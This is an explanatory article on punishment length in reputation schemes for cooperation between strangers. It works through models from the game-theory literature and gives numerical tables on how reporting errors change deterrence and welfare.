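# Punishment length in reputation schemes: the trade-off between deterring defection and recovering from errors

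## What is a reputation scheme, and what does punishment length mean in one?

A reputation scheme labels people by their past conduct so that strangers know how to treat them. It has a set of labels, a starting label for newcomers, and a rule that updates a person's label after each report on what they did. Such schemes can make cooperation worthwhile between people who deal with each other only once. When a report marks someone as a defector, other members refuse to help that person for a time. The punishment length is the number of periods this refusal lasts.

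Ratings in online marketplaces are a familiar example of a reputation scheme. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, notes that buyers and sellers on eBay or Airbnb may live thousands of miles apart, often deal only once, and can expect the courts to step in only when the misconduct is egregious. A cheated buyer who never deals with the seller again can't retaliate in a later trade, but can leave a bad rating, and the seller may then lose business with other people. Biologists call this kind of cooperation indirect reciprocity.

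### Two games between strangers

*Social Norms for Online Communities* (Zhang, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) uses a simple model of a community so large that no single member's conduct affects the whole. In each period, every member asks one randomly chosen stranger for help and receives one request, generally from a different stranger.

Each request is a gift-giving game in which only the helper has a choice. By helping, the helper loses c and the recipient gains b, where b is greater than c. If the helper refuses, both get 0. In the paper's numerical example, b is 10 and c is 1, so each member ends the period with 9 if everybody helps and 0 if everybody refuses. But a helper is always better off by 1 for refusing, whatever the rest of the community does, and the recipient will never have a chance to retaliate. Members who think only about the present meeting therefore all refuse, and each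 gets 0.

The other standard game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both partners choose at the same moment. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, write it in a normalised form, with mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0. One player's payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −l |
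| Player defects | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are positive, so defecting gives a higher payoff in either column, by g in the left and by l in the right. The condition g < 1 + l ensures that the players' total payoff is highest when both cooperate.

If two people play the gift-giving game in both directions at once, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma with g and l both equal to c/(b − c), which is 1/9 for the numbers above. Defecting is then equally tempting whatever the partner does, which isn't true of many real dilemmas. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, where joining in is always risky, but much less so when others join in too. That makes g smaller than l, which affects what simple records can achieve.

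### The parts of a scheme

Zhang and colleagues number the labels from 0 to L, so a scheme with top level 3 has four reputation levels. Newcomers start at the top level in the basic version. A behaviour rule specifies what members should do given their own level and their partner's, such as "help anyone at level 3 and refuse everyone else".

In each period, the helper sees the recipient's level and acts. The recipient reports the act to whoever keeps the records, and the update rule turns the report into a new level for the helper. Under the simplest update rule, if the reported act follows the behaviour rule, the helper rises one level, up to a maximum of L. Otherwise the helper drops to level 0, which is a full reset. At the end of the period, some members leave and newcomers replace them.

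A refusal can be good conduct here. If the behaviour rule is to refuse people at level 0, then someone who refuses them follows the rule, and the refuser's level rises. The record-keeper therefore has to know the recipient's level as well as the helper's action.

Not every system has that information. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, sort record systems by what can affect an update to a person's record. A first-order system uses only the person's own record and action. A second-order system also uses what the partner did in the same meeting, and an interdependent system, such as the one just described, can use the partner's record too. They class eBay as first-order because its users have no information on how their partner's past partners behaved. Airbnb users can look up the feedback their partners left about others, which is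 a form of second-order information.

With first-order records, a member who defects against a known cheat gets the same mark as one who defects against an honest partner, so the future penalty is the same in both cases. For members to strictly prefer cooperating with honest partners and defecting against cheats, that penalty must be larger than g but smaller than l, which is possible only if g is less than l.

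Authors use different words for the label. Wolitzky finds "record", "status level", "state" and "standing" in use, and Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, mentions reputation, membership and licence. In Kandori's paper, labels make any mutually beneficial outcome possible.

### What makes a member cooperate

Losing a good label hurts a member only in later periods, so the threat of losing it deters defection more when members care more about the future. The models represent how much they care with a discount factor, β. If β is 0.8, a benefit of 10 next period is worth 8 today.

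Members may also leave before they receive a future benefit. The turnover rate α is the share who leave each period. At α = 0.1, one member in ten leaves each period and a newcomer replaces them. The effective discount factor is patience multiplied by the chance of staying, δ = β(1 − α). With β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, δ is 0.72, so a benefit of 10 is worth 7.2 today if it comes next period, about 5.2 if it comes in two periods, and about 3.7 if it comes in three. Each period added to a punishment therefore matters less than the one before it.

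The incentive constraint requires that a member who defects expects to lose at least as much later as they gain now. Take a scheme with only two levels, correct reports, and the rule "help people at level 1, refuse people at level 0". A helper who refuses a level-1 recipient gains 1 now but goes without help worth 10 in the next period. That loss is worth 7.2 today, more than the gain of 1, so the constraint holds. If the helper gained 8 by refusing, the constraint would fail and self-interested members would refuse.

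A steady state is a distribution of labels that stays the same from one period to the next. Suppose the two-level community has 1,000 members who all follow the rule, and a fifth of reports are wrong. Each period, 200 people drop to level 0 because of these errors, and a tenth of them then leave. That leaves 180 people at level 0 in every period, though not always the same people. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for any number of levels. Assuming a steady state simplifies the analysis because a member deciding whether to help can treat the mix of labels in the population as fixed.

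### Four ways to make punishment harsher

"Longer" or "harsher" punishment can mean at least four different changes to a scheme, and the literature does not distinguish them very well. Zhang and colleagues use "punishment length" to mean the top level L in one part of their paper and the number of levels lost after a bad report in another.

- **The number of levels to climb after a full reset.** With top level L, someone who falls to 0 needs L good reports in a row to get back to the top.
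- **The step-down, M.** A bad report costs M levels instead of all of them. Zhang and colleagues compare this to credit ratings and to the risk ratings of car insurers.
- **The tolerance threshold, K.** Nothing happens until the number of bad reports reaches K, at which point the record turns from good to bad. In the strategies that Clark and colleagues study in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, it then stays bad for life.
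- **The punishment probability, φ.** A bad report triggers punishment only with some probability, and otherwise leaves the label where it was.

The example of an invented member, Ana, shows how much these differ. She receives ten reports, and the third, eighth and ninth are bad. In this example, others help her only while she is at the top level or, under the threshold scheme, while her record is good. The table shows her label after each report and how many times others refuse her because of that label in the following period.

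| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Periods refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | good | good | bad | good | good | good | good | bad | bad | good | |
| Full reset, L = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Full reset, L = 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Step-down, L = 3, M = 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
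| Threshold, K = 3 | good | good | good | good | good | good | good | good | bad | bad | 2, then all later ones |
| Full reset, L = 3, φ = ½ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Under a full reset with L = 3, Ana loses three periods of help after one isolated bad report. She loses only four after two in a row, because the ninth report restarts a recovery she had barely begun. With L = 5, she is still one step short of the top when the eighth report arrives, so the two punishments run together and she gets no help after the third report.

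A step-down of one level is a much milder punishment for the isolated bad report, which leads to one lost period. But the losses add up, and the pair of bad reports leads to three lost periods.

The threshold scheme looks the mildest over these ten reports, but it is the only one from which Ana never recovers. Raising K makes it more lenient by delaying the punishment, which always lasts for the rest of a member's time in the community. The count in Clark and colleagues' basic example is also first-order, so it would go up whether Ana defects on someone with a bad record or on an honest partner.

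In the last row, a coin toss decides whether each bad report counts. In the tosses shown, Ana escapes punishment for the third and ninth reports. Averaged over all possible tosses, she would lose 3.5 periods, against 6 when every bad report counts. An isolated punishment happens less often but still lasts three periods. Zhang and colleagues also let the probability that a bad report counts vary with a member's current level.

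The punishment length depends on the behaviour rule as well as these numbers. If members refused to help only people at level 0, a full reset with L = 3 would lead to one period of punishment after an isolated bad report instead of three, even though the labels would be the same. More levels lengthen the punishment only if people treat the middle levels worse than the top.

### How reports go wrong

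Ana may have cheated fewer than three times, because some of her three bad reports could come from errors. In an error of action, she meant to help but failed, perhaps because she lacked the means that day. The report is still accurate, since the recipient went without help. In a report error, she helped the recipient, but the record shows a refusal.

*Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* gives a formula that combines the two kinds of error. If a would-be helper fails with probability e₁ and an observer mistakes the action with probability e₂, the observer sees help with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂. The last term covers the case in which the two errors cancel out. With e₁ at 5% and e₂ at 10%, the observer mistakes 14% of intended help for defection.

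Models differ in what they mean by the error rate ε. In Zhang and colleagues' model, it is the chance that a report shows the opposite of what happened, so defection is sometimes reported as cooperation and vice versa. At ε = ½, the reports carry no information. In Clark and colleagues' 2020 paper, a mistake in either the act or the recording can cause cooperation to be recorded as defection, but defection is always recorded correctly. An error rate of 10% therefore means a less reliable record in the first model than in the second.

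How much each kind of error hurts is clearest in Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. They study communities with just two public labels, good and bad. For two well-known norms, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, they show that cooperation is stable only if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε_DC)]

where μ is the chance that the wrong label goes on the record, μₑ the chance that an intended act of help fails, and ε_DC the chance that a defection passes for help. With no errors, any b above c will do. If all three rates are 10%, b has to be at least 1.54 times c. Wrong labels do the most damage at equal rates, since they blacken cooperators and also clear defectors, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

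All of this assumes one shared record. If people keep private opinions of each other, they can disagree, which introduces another kind of error. Suppose Ana thinks Boris is a cheat and refuses him. Carla thinks Boris is honest, so she marks Ana down for wronging him. Dan shares Ana's view of Boris, so he doesn't mark her down. Carla and Dan now disagree about Ana as well, and will judge differently whoever deals with her next. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how such disagreements spread. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, report that strict norms such as Stern Judging, which work well with a public consensus, fail to sustain cooperation when opinions are private. A published record avoids the problem. Clark and colleagues suggest that letting partners learn each other's assessments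 before they act would also avoid it.

### The trade-off

If every report were correct and everyone followed the rule, nobody would ever be punished, so the threatened punishment could be very severe without doing any harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors in reports change this, because some cooperators are then always at the lower levels, and the community loses an exchange worth b − c whenever someone refuses them. Glynatsi and colleagues find that a good reputation is worth more when a bad one takes longer to repair, which strengthens the incentive to cooperate. But slow recovery also keeps people who did nothing wrong out of the exchange for longer. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) describes a danger that may be worse, in which populations get trapped in defection once bad reputations are common, and recommends giving people with bad reputations a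 reasonable chance to regain good standing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, when reports can be wrong, the best punishment is just strong enough to stop people from defecting.

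## How long must punishment last when every report is correct?

If every report is correct, punishment never falls on someone who did nothing wrong, so its length only has to give people the right incentives. We can calculate the shortest punishment that deters defection. Where people have to earn their way back into good standing, there is also a maximum length, because someone too far from good standing has no reason to cooperate.

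### The shortest exclusion that deters

The simplest punishment is exclusion. After a bad report, a member neither gives nor receives help for T periods, then returns to good standing automatically.

A member in good standing who refuses a request saves c now. In exchange, they miss T periods of normal dealings, each worth b − c. With those losses discounted by δ, refusing doesn't pay if

(b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δ^T) ≥ c

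If b = 10, c = 6 and δ = 0.9, a normal period is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to each member. A defector excluded for one period loses 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, which is less than the 6 they save by refusing a favour, so members would refuse. A second period adds 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 to the loss, bringing it to 6.84. This is more than 6, so two periods are enough.

Exclusion is quite a mild punishment when members give up this much to do a favour. An excluded member loses help worth 10, but also keeps the 6 they would have given up to help others. If a favour required giving up only 1, a single period of exclusion would leave the defector 8.1 worse off, far more than they could gain by defecting.

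Because later periods count for less, even a permanently excluded defector loses only (b − c)δ/(1 − δ), which is 36 in the example. Permanent exclusion deters defection only if this loss is at least c, which simplifies to δb ≥ c. For a benefit of 10 and a cost of 6, δ has to be at least 0.6. If members are less patient than that, no length of exclusion will get them to help. No other punishment will either, because members can always secure a payoff of 0 by refusing every request, and permanent exclusion already brings them down to 0.

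### Kandori's labels

Kandori's label scheme in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* is harsher than exclusion, because the guilty have to keep cooperating while their partners defect on them. (The same paper shows that the threat of contagion can sustain cooperation without labels.) *Social norms and choice* (Hasker 2007) writes out the label scheme for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. Someone who defects on a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets −2. These are the payoffs of the gift-giving game played in both directions, with b = 4 and c = 2.

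A person's label is the number of periods of punishment they have left, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Anyone who breaks the behaviour rule gets label 2, even if they were already being punished. Each period of following the rule then lowers the label by one. The scale is the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' reputation levels, where 0 is the worst. The record contains only this label, so it doesn't show whom a person wronged or how often they have defected.

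Under the behaviour rule, players cooperate with anyone whose label is 0 and defect on everyone else, whatever their own label. Suppose Ana defects on an innocent partner. In each of the next two periods, if she meets an innocent person, she cooperates and her partner defects, so she gets −2. Hasker describes this as repenting. After that, her label is 0 and she earns 2 a period again.

Ana's partners have two reasons to punish her, even though she did nothing to them. A partner who defects on a repentant Ana receives a payoff of 4, compared with 2 in an ordinary meeting between innocent people. A partner who spares her breaks the rule and gets label 2. Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, compares this kind of enforcement to India's caste rules as the economist George Akerlof described them, under which people who failed to treat outcastes as the code required became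 outcastes themselves.

In some games other than the prisoner's dilemma, though, punishing someone leaves the punisher much worse off, and the threat of a bad label may not be enough to make people do it. Kandori's theorem therefore needs a restriction on the game. Dal Bó uses a similar restriction, which requires that the guilty person have an action that amounts to asking for forgiveness and leaves the punisher much better off than the person asking.

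Dal Bó also shows that the restriction can be dropped if bystanders are punished too. In that version, an innocent person who meets a guilty one takes on the rest of the guilty person's punishment, and both play the punishing action until it ends. Nobody needs a reward for punishing, because going along is the quickest way for everyone involved to end the punishment.

### Who is most tempted to break the rule?

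In Hasker's example, the hardest person to get to follow the rule is someone who has just started their punishment. Ana has label 2 and meets an innocent partner who is about to defect on her. She gets −2 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects, so following the rule lowers her payoff by 2.

If she defects, her punishment starts again, and she returns to good standing in three periods instead of two. Her only loss comes two periods from now, when she earns −2 instead of 2. That loss is worth 4δ² today, so she follows the rule only if 4δ² ≥ 2, which requires δ ≥ 0.71.

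An innocent person has much more to lose. A first defection also gains them 2, but they then lose 4 in each of the next two periods. The condition is 4δ + 4δ² ≥ 2, which holds for any δ above about 0.37.

If the punishment lasted only one period, innocent and guilty people would both follow the rule only if δ were at least 0.5. Adding a second period makes innocent people easier to deter but guilty people harder to hold to the rule. Because the scheme works only if both groups follow the rule, the longer punishment requires more patience in this example.

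### The longest climb people will accept

The same problem limits the number of levels in a full-reset scheme. Under one behaviour rule that Zhang and colleagues study, people help anyone at their own level or higher and refuse anyone lower. With correct reports, everyone else is at the top level L, so a person at level 0 has to help everyone they meet and receives no help until they earn L good reports in a row.

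Refusing a request at level 0 saves c. The person is already at the bottom, so the only penalty is that they reach the top one period later than they would have. They lose one period of help, L periods from now. They therefore comply only if

δ^L · b ≥ c

Ana's condition in Hasker's example is the same formula with L = 2, b = 4 and c = 2.

With δ = 0.72, b = 10 and c = 1, the left-hand side is 1.003 when L is 7 and 0.72 when L is 8. The climb can therefore be at most seven levels long. At that length, someone at the bottom is almost indifferent, but the loss from refusing grows quickly as they rise:

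| Current level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from refusing a request today | 1.00 | 2.40 | 4.33 | 7.02 | 10.75 | 15.93 | 23.13 | 23.13 |

A person at level 6 needs one more good report to reach the top. If they refuse to help, they lose all their progress, so they are as easy to deter as someone already at the top. A person at level 0 is harder to deter because they have no progress to lose, and the help they are working towards is so far off that it is worth little to them now.

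Adding up all future gains and losses for a person at level 0 gives the same limit. If they follow the rule, they lose 1 in every period from now on and receive 10 in every period starting seven periods from now. With δ = 0.72, the total is worth about 0.01 today. With an eighth level, it would be worth about −1, and the person would do better to refuse everyone forever.

In that case the punishment would become permanent exclusion, even if the rule allowed defectors to earn their way back. The threat would still deter a first offence, since a defector loses 23.14 from permanent exclusion in this example. But a defector already loses 23.13 from a seven-level climb, so an eighth level would add almost nothing to deterrence and would remove any reason to repent.

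### How the two limits compare

The shortest exclusion and the longest climb both depend on the cost of the favour. For a benefit of 10, they are:

| Cost of helping | Shortest exclusion, δ = 0.72 | Longest climb, δ = 0.72 | Shortest exclusion, δ = 0.9 | Longest climb, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | no length works | no length works | 6 | 2 |

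When favours require more from the giver, exclusion must last longer, because refusing is more tempting and normal dealings are worth less. But people will then accept fewer steps back to good standing, because each step requires more from them.

The shortest exclusion can be longer than the longest climb because the two columns for each δ describe different punishments. A defector who must help for a period without being helped loses 10, because they still bear the cost of helping others. At c = 6 and δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 9 today, which is enough to deter defection. The loss from one period of exclusion is worth 3.6, which is not enough.

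A single period of unpaid help is enough to deter defection whenever δb ≥ c, the same condition under which permanent exclusion works. So if reports are correct, requiring more periods of unpaid help never lets a community sustain favours with a higher c. In one of their proofs, Zhang and colleagues use only two levels to get everyone helping under this condition.

The limit is really on how bad the punishment is for the person serving it, and only indirectly on how long it lasts. Dal Bó mentions a scheme with just two labels, in which each guilty person who follows the rule has some chance p of being forgiven each period. If the guilty must help without being helped, as before, they comply as long as

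p ≥ c(1 − δ) / [δ(b − c)]

With b = 10, c = 1 and δ = 0.72, the chance p that a period of good conduct ends the punishment can be as low as 0.043. The average punishment then lasts 23 periods, more than three times as long as the longest fixed punishment, which lasts seven. People accept this because any period of good conduct, even the first, could be the last one they need.

### What a folk theorem claims

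Kandori's label result is a folk theorem, which is a result about which outcomes patient people can sustain when they keep interacting. Wolitzky gives two conditions for such an outcome. It must be feasible, meaning that some combination of actions produces its payoffs. It must also be individually rational, meaning that each person gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them even when that person responds as well as possible. In both games used here, that lowest payoff is 0.

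In Dal Bó's version, any feasible outcome that gives everyone more than this minimum can be an equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. Each player needs to see only their own label and their partner's, not each other's histories. A punishment of T periods uses T + 1 labels.

A folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible, and some of them are very unfair. Dal Bó gives the example of a society with one king and three serfs, who meet at random. The king always defects. The serfs cooperate with everyone, including the king, unless somebody breaks the rule. Mutual cooperation pays 2, cooperating with a defector pays −3, and defecting on a cooperator pays 4, so the king gets 4 every period and each serf averages a third of a point. The serfs would get 0 if everyone defected, so the threat of everyone defecting forever keeps them cooperating if δ is above 0.9. The theorem doesn't predict whether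 a community will reach this outcome, the fair one, or universal defection, which is also an equilibrium.

The punishment length T in Dal Bó's proof must be long enough to outweigh any one-time gain, but short enough that a person serving the punishment still expects a positive payoff overall. As δ approaches 1, T grows only fast enough to keep δ^T at a fixed value between 0 and 1. For the gift-giving game with unpaid help, the second requirement is δ^T · b > c, which is the same as the limit on the climb except when the two sides are exactly equal. So the limit doesn't depend on the particular rule that Zhang and colleagues chose.

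### Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite's version

The other main label theorem is in *Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1995), which formalised this kind of strategy and proved a folk theorem for a continuum of people, a population so large that no individual affects it. Kandori then proved a folk theorem for finite populations. Hasker describes Kandori's theorem as an extension of the continuum result, although Kandori's was published first.

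Their solution concept is the norm equilibrium. As Kawakami (2020) explains in *Norm Equilibria in Random Matching Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, it requires that following the behaviour rule be in each member's interest and that the distribution of labels be a steady state. Dal Bó considers this a weak concept because it is not "perfect", meaning it doesn't require the rule to stay in people's interest after every possible series of defections.

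In a continuum of people, one person's defection leaves the mix of labels unchanged, but in a village of twenty, five defections would change whom everybody is likely to meet. Innocent people might then wonder whether the rule was still worth following. Kandori's scheme avoids this problem by guaranteeing an innocent person at least the payoff from mutual cooperation, whoever they meet. Even a village full of guilty people therefore gives them no reason to abandon the rule.

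### Why extra length costs nothing

When reports are correct and everyone follows the rule, nobody leaves the top level. In the gift-giving example with b = 10 and c = 1, every member earns 9 per period whether the top level is 1 or 7. Kawakami likewise notes that in norm equilibria with perfect observation, everyone has the same label and takes the same action, so the norm's punishments are never used.

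A community could therefore choose any length between the two limits and be equally well off. Plain exclusion has no upper limit, since excluded people only have to wait, and even a lifelong ban would leave the community no worse off.

A short climb still tolerates a wrong estimate of δ better. Going from one level to seven raises the loss facing a potential first offender from 7.2 to 23.1, though 1 is enough to deter defection. But it reduces the loss facing someone at level 0 from 7.2 to barely more than 1. If δ were 0.70 instead of 0.72, that loss would fall to 0.82 and the seven-level scheme would stop working as intended. The one-level scheme would work for any δ down to 0.1. A designer who isn't sure how patient the members are should probably choose the shorter climb, even though neither does any harm if the estimate is right.

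### What these results assume

Most importantly, extra length is free only if there are no mistakes.

A longer punishment is also harmless only because newcomers start at the top level. If they started at level 0, some people would always be climbing, even with perfect reports. If a tenth of members left each period and the climb were seven levels, just over half of the community would be below the top at any time.

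In a large population, showing people their partner's current label requires an efficient way to collect and pass on information, as Ahn and Suominen (1999) point out in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*. Their examples are a medieval law judge and a credit bureau that tracks everyone's transactions. The record-keeper in Kandori's scheme also has to tell justified defections from unjustified ones, which is impossible with first-order records.

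Kandori's scheme relies on people meeting at random. Hasker shows that it can fail if even one person chooses their partner. An innocent person has a reason to choose a guilty partner, since they can defect on that partner and get a payoff of 4. Hasker's counterexample has four people in two groups of two, with each person meeting someone from the other group. Three of the four have just defected, and the one innocent person chooses first.

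Suppose the innocent person chooses Ana. If she cooperates, she gets −2 now and −2 again next period, because the two guilty candidates are then equally attractive and Hasker assumes that people break such ties by keeping their last partner. If she defects, she gets 0 now, and the innocent person next picks the other guilty candidate, who has defected less often. Ana then meets a fellow defector and gets 0 again, although her punishment lasts a period longer. Cooperating raises her future payoff by δ(4δ − 2). For any δ below 1, this is less than the 2 she gains now by defecting, so she defects again however patient she is. Hasker's remedy is to punish only the person in each meeting who defected most recently and forgive the other.

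## What do reporting errors do to a scheme with long punishment?

Once reports can be wrong, lengthening the punishment starts to do harm, because it keeps falsely reported cooperators without help for longer. Errors also weaken deterrence, because some defectors get good reports and some cooperators get bad ones. Under one of the two behaviour rules below, a long punishment deters defection less than a shorter one.

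The full-reset model of Zhang and colleagues is simple enough to work through by hand. Their standard example uses b = 10, c = 1, β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, which make δ = 0.72, and an error rate of ε = 0.2, meaning one report in five is wrong. Most real systems probably have fewer errors, but the high rate makes the effects easy to see. The tables below are calculated from the model's formulas.

### Who ends up at each level

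Suppose that everybody follows the behaviour rule, and let η(θ) be the share of members at level θ. As in the earlier example with 1,000 members, the people at level 0 are those who have just received a false report and stayed in the community:

η(0) = (1 − α)ε

A member at level 1 must have been at level 0 one period earlier, stayed, and received a correct report. That multiplies the share by (1 − α)(1 − ε), and so does each further step up. For every level below the top,

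η(θ) = (1 − α)^(θ+1) · (1 − ε)^θ · ε

If level 3 is the top, 18% of members are at level 0, 13% at level 1, 9% at level 2 and 60% at level 3. So in a community where nobody has ever cheated, 40% of members are below the top level at any time.

The formula for the lower levels doesn't contain L, so raising the top level from 3 to 4 leaves the first three shares unchanged and moves another 7% of members out of the top group. These members have exactly three good reports since their last bad one, and would be in good standing under the shorter scheme. The behaviour rule doesn't affect the shares either, as long as people follow it. Zhang and colleagues show that the community settles into this distribution within L + 1 periods from any starting point.

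The climb also takes more periods on average than it has levels, because another false report can interrupt it. At a 20% error rate, people who stay in the community take an average of 4.8 periods to finish a three-level climb, and only 51% of them finish it without falling back. A seven-level climb takes an average of 18.8 periods, and only 21% finish it without falling back.

A scheme can avoid these relapses. Zhang and van der Schaar (2011), in *Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications*, model a website that bars paid workers for a fixed number of periods after too many bad reports. A barred worker does no tasks and so can't be wrongly reported, and the worker's reputation rises by one level each period until the ban ends. If members of the full-reset scheme were also protected from errors while their reputations recovered, 67% of them would be at the top with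 L = 3, instead of 60%.

### How errors weaken the incentive

A member who helps loses c now. They move to the next level with probability 1 − ε and fall to level 0 with probability ε. (Someone already at the top stays there instead of moving up.) A member who wrongly refuses keeps c, and the two probabilities change places. Helping therefore raises the chance of the better outcome from ε to 1 − ε, a difference of 1 − 2ε. The incentive constraint becomes

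δ(1 − 2ε)[v(next level) − v(0)] ≥ c

where v is the value today of everything a member at that level can expect from now on. The left-hand side is the expected future loss from one refusal, or the deterrent for short. At 20% errors, 1 − 2ε is 0.6. A defector has an 80% chance of a bad report, but a cooperator already has a 20% chance, so defecting adds only 60 percentage points.

The constraint covers only a single refusal, after which the member goes back to following the rule. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2012) show in *Designing Social Norm Based Incentive Schemes to Sustain Cooperation* that this is enough, because a member who can't gain from any single refusal can't gain from a longer plan of defection either.

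Errors also reduce the difference in the brackets, because a good label is less worth protecting if its holder may well lose it by accident. Suppose Ana is at the top and Boris is at level 0. Both face the same risk of a false report, which would leave either of them at level 0 with the same prospects. Ana therefore keeps her lead next period only if the report is correct. When comparing their futures, we multiply each later period's difference by δ(1 − ε) rather than δ, which is 0.576 rather than 0.72 in the example.

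### Rule A: everyone helps members at the top

Under the first behaviour rule, everyone helps clients at the top level and refuses all others. Members below the top have to help without being helped.

Ana, at the top, receives help worth 10 in each period until Boris could catch up, which takes L periods. The difference between their prospects is

v(L) − v(0) = b[1 + δ(1 − ε) + … + (δ(1 − ε))^(L−1)]

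Boris has less to lose by refusing. As without errors, a refusal only delays his return to the top, so the difference between levels 1 and 0 is a single period of help, which comes L − 1 periods after the next one. That help is worth b(δ(1 − ε))^(L−1).

Only members at the top receive help, so welfare, the average payoff per period, is the share of members at the top times b − c.

| Top level L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
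|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the top | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Welfare | 7.38 | 6.21 | 5.37 | rule fails |
| Deterrent at the top level | 4.32 | 6.81 | 8.24 | 9.07 |
| Deterrent at level 0 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 1.43 | 0.83 |
| Deterrent at the top, correct reports | 7.20 | 12.38 | 16.12 | 18.80 |
| Deterrent at level 0, correct reports | 7.20 | 5.18 | 3.73 | 2.69 |

With two levels, the deterrent is already more than four times the cost of helping, so members at the top don't need a stronger one. Going from L = 1 to L = 3 nearly doubles the deterrent for them, cuts it by two thirds for members at the bottom, and reduces welfare by 27%.

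At L = 4, a refusal at level 0 leads to an expected loss of 0.83 and saves 1, so people at the bottom stop helping and the rule collapses. With correct reports, members would accept a climb of seven levels. How quickly this limit falls depends on the error rate:

| Error rate | 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest climb people accept | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
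| Welfare at that length | 9.00 | 8.63 | 7.48 | 6.22 | 5.37 | 5.04 | 5.76 |
| Welfare with L = 1 | 9.00 | 8.92 | 8.60 | 8.19 | 7.38 | 6.57 | 5.76 |

Even a one-level climb fails when the error rate is above about 43%. At a 1% error rate, the longest workable climb lowers the average payoff per member by only 0.29 per period compared with the shortest, so a designer with very good records could choose the length without much care. At 10%, the difference is almost 2, out of a possible 9.

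Rule A's deterrent of 4.32 is much more than the cost of 1, so a gentler rule can still deter defection. Under the rule from the previous section, people help anyone at their own level or higher, so members at level 0 also help one another. Zhang and colleagues show that this is the best two-level rule when c is 1. It raises welfare from 7.38 to 7.67 and lowers the deterrent to 3.62, which is still well above the cost.

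Higher turnover can raise welfare, but it also weakens deterrence. Newcomers start at the top, so a community with more of them has fewer people in bad standing. Under Rule A with L = 3, welfare would be 4.61 if nobody ever left, compared with 5.37 at 10% turnover and 6.05 at 20%. However, people who expect to leave soon care less about their label. At 20% turnover, the deterrent at level 0 is 1.01, barely above the cost of helping, and any noticeable increase in turnover makes the rule fail. When Zhang and colleagues choose the best rule for each turnover rate, they also find that welfare tends to rise with turnover until cooperation becomes impossible.

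### Rule B: members at the top help only one another

Under the second behaviour rule, members at the top help only each other. Members below the top neither give nor receive help. This resembles plain exclusion, since they only have to wait. But a false report can still interrupt the wait. The rule requires them to refuse help, so a report that one of them helped counts as a violation and sends that member back to level 0.

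Because people below the top have nothing to gain by breaking this rule, only the deterrent at the top matters. It is easy to calculate. A member at the top gives help when the person asking is also at the top, and receives help when the person they ask is. Their expected payoff is therefore η(L)(b − c) per period, against 0 for everyone else. The deterrent is

δ(1 − 2ε) · η(L)(b − c) · [1 + δ(1 − ε) + … + (δ(1 − ε))^(L−1)]

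Welfare is η(L)²(b − c), since help requires both people to be at the top.

| Top level L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the top | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Welfare | 6.05 | 4.29 | 3.21 | 2.53 | 2.09 |
| Deterrent at the top level | 3.19 | 4.23 | 4.43 | 4.32 | 4.14 |
| Deterrent at the top, correct reports | 6.48 | 11.15 | 14.50 | 16.92 | 18.66 |

When some reports are wrong, the deterrent peaks at a punishment length of L = 3 and then falls, because the reward for good standing is access to other people in good standing, and longer punishment leaves fewer of them. If all reports are correct, the deterrent keeps growing with length.

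Going from one level to two makes the punishment last longer, which raises the sum in brackets by 58%. The top group shrinks by only 16%, so deterrence improves. Going from three levels to four raises the sum by just 10%, because the extra period is far in the future and another false report may come first. The top group shrinks by 11%. A defector loses one more period of membership, but membership is worth less in every period because the group is smaller, so deterrence weakens slightly.

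When reports contain errors, the length of punishment can decide whether a scheme works. Suppose helping cost 3.25 instead of 1. The deterrent would be 3.17 with L = 2, 3.32 with L = 3 and 3.24 with L = 4. Only L = 3 would keep people helping, because only then would the deterrent exceed the cost. A community that saw defection at L = 4 and responded by lengthening the punishment would make things worse.

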